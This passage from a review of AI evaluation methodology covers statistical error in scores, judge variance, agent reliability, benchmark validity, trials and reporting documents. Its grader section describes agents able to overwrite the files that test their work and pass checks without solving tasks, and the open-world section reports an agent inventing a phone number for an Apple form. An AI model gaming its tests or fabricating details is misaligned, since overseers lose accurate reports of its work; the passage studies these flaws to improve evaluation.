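But the correction is sensitive to the error rate the evaluator assumes for the judge. If the evaluator believes that the judge wrongly flags 4% of safe replies rather than 5%, the corrected estimate is 3.3%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and others on calibrating a judge for this purpose when a developer wants to certify that failures are below some limit. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that evaluators need to check each automated grader on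 the specific task it will mark.

### Error bars for one score

Even with perfect marking, a score depends on which items happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The standard error then estimates how far the score would typically vary from one sample to another:

SE = √[Var(s) / n]

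Here s is the score on one item and n is the number of items. When every answer is either right or wrong, the formula becomes √[p(1 − p) / n], where p is the share of right answers. A model that gets 72% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 68% to 76%.

The formula assumes that items are independent, which fails when they come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for this:

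SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group, and s̄ is the average score. If results within a group tend to rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the error grows. On DROP, the clustered error was 1.34 points, about three times the unclustered error of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the unclustered one.

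Evaluators can ask each question several times and average the results, which reduces the part of the error that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Answers to the same question are also correlated, so counting 500 questions asked four times as 2,000 independent results would understate the error.

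Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, just to make scores steadier. In principle, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always get it right at a temperature of zero, while a model with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. In Miller's example, the variance stays the same when the model answers each question once, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

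### Comparing two models

Suppose two models take the same 500-item test and score 72% and 69%. Someone who has only the two scores must combine their standard errors:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(2.0² + 2.1²) = 2.9 points

The 95% interval for the 3-point lead runs from about −2.7 to 8.7 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a small lead for the other model.

With the results for each item, the evaluator can do better. Both models probably solve the easy questions and miss the hardest ones, so those items contribute nothing to the difference. Say the models disagree on 65 items, of which the first gets 40 right and the second gets 25. The difference d is then 1 on 40 items, −1 on 25, and 0 on the other 435:

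Var(d) = 65/500 − 0.03² = 0.129

SE(paired) = √[Var(d) / n] = √(0.129 / 500) = 1.6 points

The interval shrinks to about −0.2 to 6.2 points. It still includes zero, though only just.

An evaluator can find out beforehand whether a test is large enough. Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, Miller's formula gives the number of items as

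n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across items in the gap between the models' expected scores, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances in each model's repeated answers, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers per item. With one answer per item, the middle bracket equals Var(d), or 0.129 in the example. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 1,100 items. An unpaired comparison replaces the bracket with 0.416, the sum of the two models' separate variances, and needs about 3,600. With only 500 items, even the paired test would detect a true 3-point lead less than half the time.

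The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of comparisons. Five models form ten pairs, and if the comparisons were independent and all the models equal, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, corrects for every pair, not only the ones a user chooses to report.

These methods are old and mostly easy to apply, yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

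### Errors that more questions cannot reduce

Miller's intervals can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions, such as the AIME problems, and they don't account for error introduced by the prompt or the judge.

Messing estimates how much uncertainty these choices add. He gave 141 replies from AILuminate to three model judges, with several versions of the judging prompt, and split the variance in the average safety score into its sources. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of it. Disagreements over particular replies and differences in how the prompt wording affected each judge brought the judges' share to about 73%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

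Adding questions does not reduce the error from picking one judge. If judges typically differ by 2 points in strictness, a score of 72% on 500 questions has a sampling error of 2.0 points and a total standard error of √(2.0² + 2.0²) = 2.8 points. With 50,000 questions, the sampling error falls to 0.2, but the total is still 2.0. Messing finds that conventional confidence intervals therefore become less trustworthy as tests grow.

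Adding judges may be a better use of money. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error on AILuminate, at nine times the cost. Running every combination of prompt and judge with repeated answers would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge, the choice of items accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt for under 3%. Messing suggests running a small pilot study to find the main source of error before spending the full budget.

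Three judges provide only weak evidence of how much judges vary in general, although the result held when Messing removed each in turn. His corrected intervals are meant for conclusions that should hold with other judges, and he acknowledges that they are too wide for someone interested only in a fixed panel. Some judge error also cancels out when models are compared. If a strict judge takes 2 points off both models, the gap between them stays the same, but a judge that favours one model changes the gap.

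Averaging several judges' scores evens out their differences but does not reduce the mistakes they share. In Gurram's study, a panel of three models agreed with people less than GPT-4o-mini did alone. Messing likewise notes that his method measures reliability, and that finding out which judge is right requires trusted labels.

### What hierarchical models add

Test results often come in layers: repeated answers to a question, questions within a subject, and subjects within a benchmark. A hierarchical model estimates all the layers together. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that this works better than simple error bars when data are scarce. They say standard methods need at least 20 to 30 results per group, while a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

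Partial pooling improves the estimate for one group by drawing on results from similar groups. Suppose an agent solves 4 of 5 tasks in one category and about half the tasks in many related ones. The 5 tasks alone suggest a success rate of 80%, but that result could easily be luck. If the spread among the other categories justifies giving them the weight of 20 tasks, 10 of them solved, the estimate becomes (4 + 10) / (5 + 20) = 56%. The estimate for a category with 100 tasks would move much less. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses this kind of model to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions.

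HiBayES is also Bayesian. It combines the data with a prior, which is a stated assumption about which success rates are plausible, and produces a range of probable values. This is useful when a developer has promised to act once a model solves, say, 25% of dangerous tasks. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% shouldn't lead to opposite conclusions about safety, and a Bayesian analysis can instead give the probability that the true rate is above 25%. With very few results, the prior can strongly affect that probability, so evaluators need to publish the prior. Luettgau and colleagues respond to concerns about the prior's influence by noting that a stated assumption is at least open to criticism.

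Luettgau and colleagues' own examples show a modest benefit from the hierarchical model on large tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is 78%, close to the reasoning score because most of the questions were on reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two scores. Averaging the two scores would give the same result, though they say it wouldn't give a reliable standard error. When they compared Claude with GPT-4o, the hierarchical analysis found similar differences to ordinary statistical tests.

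One of their rules treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs caution because a model tested on very few tasks has a wide interval, and another model's interval may fit inside it only because there is too little data.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the data don't show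 which would do better on similar questions.

The simplest model of this kind sets the log-odds of a right answer equal to the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes results for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods and had narrower intervals, but it relies on more assumptions. It also showed differences that an average conceals. The models scored about 83% on both a set of reasoning problems about tables of data and a set about logical fallacies. On the tables set, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. They were less consistent on each question about logical fallacies. The tables set therefore needs more questions, while repeating the questions more times would help to pin down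 the score on the fallacies set.

### One success and reliable success

Consistency matters most for agents, because they take actions as well as answer questions. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts but only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding all five times. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check five solutions and keep one that works, while a company whose agent issues refunds unsupervised needs to know pass^k.

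An average of 80% doesn't determine either figure. Another agent might solve the same 80% of the tasks on every attempt and never solve the rest, so its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%. Its users could learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a score for outcome consistency:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

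where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. The agent that always or never succeeds gets 1, and the one with an 80% chance on every task gets 0.36. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. With five runs per task, as in their experiments, the formula also tends to flatter inconsistent agents. An agent with an even chance on every task should get 0, but it would average 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly and often come out lopsided.

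Consistency is one of four aspects of reliability that they take from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and they use twelve measures in all. To test robustness, they reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail, and compare accuracy before and after. For predictability, they check whether agents' stated confidence matches their success. Safety covers how often agents break rules and how serious the violations are. They report it separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

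Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, even as accuracy improved. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to how a task was worded. Newer models' confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures.

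These findings cover two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and rely on a model judge to assess safety. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate Claude Fable 5.2, so the plateau may not have lasted, but the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) brought the research to NIST's attention while the agency was drafting its benchmark guidance. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate, reported with an interval. In its tests on mathematics contests, the estimate produced stable rankings with fewer attempts.

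### Graders that pass failed work

Grading an agent usually means checking what it has done to a database, a website or a set of files. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven of them, success on a task didn't reliably require the ability being tested, and in seven the grader didn't reliably detect success.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some requests are impossible, and an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
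| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the input numbers but not their shape or layout in memory | Correctness is overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena, website tasks | Text matching ignores irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | Performance is overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
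| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | Real websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One leading agent's score is 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35% on the same airline tasks. The impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, were reasonable to include, since a good agent should refuse them. But the grader scored an agent that did nothing the same as one that refused because of the rules.

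Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and tried it on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked only for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in its request, even where it would never run. This flaw had overstated performance by 32.5%. Another fault was found because agents consistently passed one kind of attack in trial runs, which suggested a shortcut.

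Faulty graders distort measures of reliability as well. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 for their main results. Agents seemed much better calibrated on those 26 than on the full set. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the grader marks it wrong.

### Whether grading errors multiply

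In *Measurement Without Validity*, published in August 2026, Caban argues that such errors compound. He gives each stage of an agent test a validity between 0 and 1, and proposes that

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ describes how well the tasks represent the construct, V₂ how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and V₃ how well the grading agrees with an independent standard. Losses compound across the stages, so if they keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% survives.

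The formula itself has much weaker support. Caban calls it a heuristic rather than a theorem, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. It multiplies unlike quantities, such as a share of faulty tasks and an agreement coefficient. Errors can also offset one another, as when a lenient grader raises scores while a broken website lowers them.

Caban doesn't calculate a total for any of the benchmarks he discusses, because none has a suitable figure for V₃. Three of them score answers by fixed rules, such as comparing the final state of a database with the expected one. V₃ is undefined for these three because there is no second rater to agree with, though the rules may still be wrong.

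His other inputs are rough too. He sets V₁ at 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, but bases this on the airline tasks, 38% of which a do-nothing agent passed. He takes V₂ from a study that compared simulated shoppers with real ones, setting it at 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whom the simulation matched less well. Zhu and colleagues found that only 6% of the retail tasks were impossible requests that a do-nothing agent passes. With that figure, V₁ would be 0.94, and V₁ × V₂ for speakers of Standard American English would rise from 0.55 to 0.83, a much smaller loss of validity.

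## Checking scores against other tests and against results in use

A score can be invalid even if the grading is good and the error bars are accurate. Evaluators can check validity by comparing models' scores with the same models' scores on other benchmarks and with what happens when people use the models for real work.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should agree more closely with each other (convergent evidence) than with scores on a history trivia benchmark (discriminant evidence). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis by Ryan Kearns, explains that if every benchmark agreed equally well with every other, we would have no reason to think the mathematics benchmarks measured anything specifically mathematical.

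Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* covers more than a dozen benchmarks, each categorized as mathematics, coding, reasoning or other. Kearns compared 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests.

| Pair of tests | Rank correlation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same category (median, Epoch AI) | 0.79 | Convergent |
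| Different categories (median, Epoch AI) | 0.68 | Discriminant, but weak |
| Two tasks about recalling details from a list (Kearns) | 0.93 | Convergent |
| Judging statements about sport, and working out who is lying (Kearns) | 0.11 | Discriminant |

Epoch AI's two medians are close together, so a coding benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as a mathematics benchmark. (Its method notes swap the medians, apparently by mistake.) Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. One of the measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Benchmarks that cover only recent models can disagree more. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models.

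Unreliable tests make a correlation look weaker than it is. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

Two tests with a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 will show a correlation of only 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.62. A reader might conclude from this that the tests measure rather different things. An evaluator who knows the reliabilities can divide by √(0.8 × 0.6) to recover the 0.9, but one who wrongly believes both are 0.8 will get 0.78.

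Averaging over many tasks can make an overall score reliable even when single results are not. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark on which only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs, yet the models' overall scores correlated at 0.98 or higher between runs. If two benchmarks were both that reliable, random error would lower a true correlation of 0.9 between them only to 0.88.

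Repeating a test with the same harness doesn't reveal errors that the harness makes every time. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, compared some of its model rankings with those from HELM, an older collection of results. On ten benchmarks the average rank correlation was 0.74. On four others, where a free reply had to match a label exactly, it was 0.25. The correlation was probably lower on those four because HELM's prompts included solved examples that showed the expected format. Only three models appeared in both collections, so these figures are rough.

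### Latent factors

A table of correlations becomes hard to read once there are dozens of benchmarks. Psychologists summarise such tables with a latent-factor model, which explains many observed scores by a few unobserved abilities:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on all the benchmarks, and f is the shorter list of its abilities. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is the error particular to each benchmark, caused for example by a confusing answer format. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on mathematics and 0.3 on reading, a model one unit above average in mathematics and average in reading should score 0.8 units above average on it, plus or minus the error.

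The loadings provide both kinds of evidence. Two mathematics benchmarks should load strongly on the same factor, and a trivia benchmark should load weakly on it. In an exploratory analysis, the software estimates all the loadings, and researchers name the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which benchmarks depend on which ability, then check whether the data fit, which is a stricter test.

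Kearns describes two earlier studies of this kind. Burnell and others found three factors in the results of 29 language models. The largest, which they named comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found a factor common to every benchmark that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They named it "Artificial General Ability", by analogy with general intelligence in people.

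### Separating size from ability

Kearns suspects that such general factors mostly reflect model size. Similarly, if children aged four to fourteen were tested on spelling, running and arithmetic, the older ones would do better at all three, so the analysis would find a strong general factor that largely reflected age.

Scaling laws account for model size directly. In their usual form for benchmarks, the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of a model's size or training computation. A later version by Ruan and others predicts new scores from a few components extracted from old ones. Kearns shows that their extraction method amounts to a factor model with the measurement error, e, set to zero. If a model fails a benchmark because of an odd answer format, the method therefore counts the failure as a lack of ability.

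Kearns's structured model keeps both size and error. In effect, it adds a second equation to the first:

f = w log n + u

where n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size raises each ability, and u is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

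Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on the 19 tasks, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that had tested open models. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed what model size could predict, so size explains part of the agreement between tasks, but a substantial part remains.

In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is an illusion. But elsewhere in the thesis, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. One factor in the structured model even tracks size more closely than the dominant factor did (R²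 of 0.554 against 0.474, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Adding size did improve the scores that reward a model for explaining the data simply, though it made the fit slightly worse.

Kearns then tested how well the methods predicted the top 20% of scores on each task after learning from the lowest 80% and from the other 18 tasks. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for Ruan's method and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat Ruan's method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated. Pairing them by task suits these data better and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. About 70% of the structured model's total advantage over Ruan's method comes from a single task on the order of events.

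The thesis therefore makes a good case for separating size, ability and error, but its case that its own model predicts better is much weaker. The sample may also be less informative than its size suggests, because many leaderboard entries are variants of the same few models. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 entries to 591 for this reason, while Kearns dropped only those with missing results. All the tasks were multiple-choice, so the ability they measure in common may partly be skill with that format.

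### What a merged scale can mean

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose models the index ranks. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With α set to 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

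The method can compare an old model and a new one that have no benchmark in common. If a third model has scores on both the old benchmark and the new one, those scores show how much harder the new benchmark is. This makes the index useful for tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate.

The index also has some support from outside its own data. Ho and colleagues used it to predict METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, and got an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62. One of them, FrontierMath, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models.

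A value on the index means nothing by itself. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. Other numbers would have worked equally well, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15% more capable than one at 130.

Comparing the sizes of two gaps is also risky. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, disputes this by comparing the scale to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130. The essay is right that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, because someone could stretch the top of the scale, change the curves to match, and still predict exactly the same benchmark scores.

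A single number also cannot show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues concede that the single-number assumption is false, but they use it for simplicity. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their index values predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single component accounted for about half the variation in the underlying scores. A much smaller second component separated Claude models, which were good at agent tasks and weaker at vision and mathematics, from the rest. The article offers two explanations for the large component. Models may have one deep ability that helps with everything, or developers may be working separately on every skill that customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but only the first explanation gives a reason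 to expect a model with a high index to do well on a task that no developer has trained for.

Methods like these can still reduce noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that, on every agent benchmark it examined, estimates of a latent ability agreed with benchmark scores from other sources better than plain averages did. Agreement with other benchmark scores doesn't show that the estimates predict performance at work.

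### An exam and a set of freelance jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports four models' results on both this index and Humanity's Last Exam.

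| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

The 74.2% and 41.3% count different things, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the exam is invalid. The exam gives credit for each question, while a freelance project succeeds or fails as a whole. If a project had ten steps and an agent got each one right 92% of the time, independently, it would complete only 43% of projects without a mistake. The gap also depends on how hard the designers chose to make each test, and easier projects would have narrowed it without any change to the model.

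The two tests are also meant to measure different constructs. Humanity's Last Exam is meant to measure expert academic knowledge and reasoning, and someone can have plenty of both and still be poor at editing a video to a client's brief. The gap does refute the broader claim that a model that scores 74% on the exam can do about 74% of professional work.

The order of the models is better evidence about how the tests relate. Five of the six pairs of models are in the same order on both tests, and only Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra change places. But with four models, an order at least this similar would arise by chance one time in six, and three of the four come from one developer.

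Exam scores are a poor guide to how much agents differ in project success. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by 8.6 points while the share of successful projects more than doubled. GPT-6 Astra trails Fable 5.1 by 8.4 points on the exam, yet completes slightly more projects. For a buyer who wants an agent for freelance work, the second column is more useful than the exam score.

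### Randomised trials

The Remote Labor Index measures what agents produce by themselves. In ordinary use, the result also depends on what people ask and what they do with the reply. A randomised trial measures the result of people using AI by giving it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Neither medical exam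 questions nor tests with simulated patients had predicted this failure. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the relevant facts from users, but a higher exam score alone wouldn't show that.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, groups 33 guidelines for such trials under transparency and four kinds of validity. The validity guidelines cover whether the outcome measures the right construct, whether AI access caused the difference, how far the result applies to other people and settings, and whether the statistics support it.

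Several of the guidelines deal with problems that a drug trial wouldn't have in the same form. A developer may update the model during the trial, so researchers should use one fixed version throughout. People in the control group may also use AI anyway. Suppose AI raises the success rate by 10 points, but 40% of the control group uses it and 10% of the AI group never does. The trial would then show a difference of about 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5 points, half the real effect.

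The guidelines also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about what AI causes. The stated reason is that false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. Under the stricter threshold, a trial needs about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Recruiting them takes longer, and by then the model may be out of date.

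The paper's template for reporting a result is useful even without the rest of its guidelines. It requires researchers to name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison group and the period. Reported this way, the medical trial supports a claim about members of the public using three particular models on set scenarios, but not about doctors or AI in general. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better trials.

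### Open-world evaluations

Some tasks are too long and expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose running a few such tasks in real settings and studying closely what the agent does. People may step in when an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software), is unrelated to the ability being tested.

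For their first experiment, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

The agent needed five interventions. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth came when the agent lost track of login details it had already received. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, the agent cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3 without being prompted.

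A pass-or-fail score would have missed much of this. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for one. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch did nothing, so approval was only a rough sign of quality.

The experiment shows that publication with very little help is possible, so Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple, four weeks before announcing the result, that automated submissions might follow. But they say such a test can't rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ by more than two different models do. It also can't establish reliability, since a single success may be luck.

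### Monitoring data

Once a system is in use, its operator collects large amounts of data about real conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of automated driving in the United States to explain why such data often can't be used to decide which system is best.

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements and miles driven. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. A federal order requires reports of certain crashes. Those reports may be incomplete or duplicated, and they don't include miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are just as safe.

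Dividing disengagements by miles driven helps, but it isn't enough when companies drive on different roads. Suppose company A has 1 disengagement per 10,000 miles on motorways and 10 in cities, while company B has 0.8 and 8. If A does 90% of its driving on motorways and B only 20%, A's overall rate is 1.9 per 10,000 miles and B's is 6.6. B looks more than three times worse, though its rate is lower on each kind of road.

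Disengagement counts are an imperfect measure of danger, because a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait. Serious crashes are closer to what people care about, but they are so rare that Lin and colleagues estimate it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference.

A better comparison matches miles, places and conditions. One study compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison depended on detailed records from Waymo, which had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would still let operators take part in evaluations, since outsiders often lack the data. They want evaluators to settle in advance on an "evaluation contract" that specifies the claim, the outcome that represents it, the exposure, the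 conditions, the comparison group, and who controls the data.

The same problem arises with chatbots. If one company reports twice as many harmful replies as another, it may have a worse model, more users, riskier users or a better system for catching harm. Monitoring is meant to find faults that need fixing, and the count can still help the company do that.

### Whether a dependable ranking is enough

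Many of these difficulties matter less if a benchmark only has to rank models correctly. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reviews the common complaints that benchmarks narrow research, encourage gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. But Hardt argues that rankings are surprisingly reliable where scores are not, and that they are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

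The best evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main systems of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the systems ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise concludes that ImageNet gives far more secure support to claims about which system is better than to claims about error rates.

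Rankings of language models can be stable too. On the teamwork benchmark, the models ranked in nearly the same order on new tasks as on the public ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts missing scores from known ones. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. The method did less well on closer pairs, which often matter to people choosing between leading models.

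An engineer comparing two training methods may need only a ranking, and errors that lower every model's score equally don't change the ranking.

The ImageNot result may not carry over to today's language models. The researchers trained every system on the same data, while language model developers choose their own training data and can tune a model for a popular benchmark. A ranking is also useful only if the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet rank the same models differently for stereotyping, and even if each ranking were dependable, we still wouldn't know which to believe.

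Many decisions also depend on how good a system is, and the best one available may not be good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks second of the four models on the Remote Labor Index, but its work falls short of a professional's on nearly four in five projects.

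## Documents that report an evaluation: cards, factsheets and checklists

According to *Rollout Cards* (2026), LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another, because the two used different prompt templates and extracted answers differently. A reader who sees only one of these scores can't tell that the choice of harness changed the result by about 15 points.

To interpret a score, readers need to know what claim the evaluators want it to support, how many questions the model answered, and how the evaluators chose the questions and marked the answers. They also need to know the exact version of the model and the prompts, tools and safeguards it was tested with. They need the margin of error and another score to compare it with, such as a human expert's. And they need to know who ran the test, who paid for it, and what else the evaluators tried before settling on the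 published result.

Different people know these facts. A benchmark's makers know how they wrote and checked the questions, the developer knows the model's settings, and an outside auditor knows what access the developer allowed. This helps explain why researchers have proposed so many separate documents.

### Datasheets and model cards

The first documents of this kind described datasets and models. Datasheets, which Gebru and others proposed, record how a dataset's makers built it and what they intended it for. Model cards, which Mitchell and others introduced in 2019, record a model's intended uses and its performance, including differences between demographic groups. FactSheets, from the same year, are declarations by the supplier of an AI service. BenchmarkCards, from 2024, describe what a benchmark measures and how to read its results.

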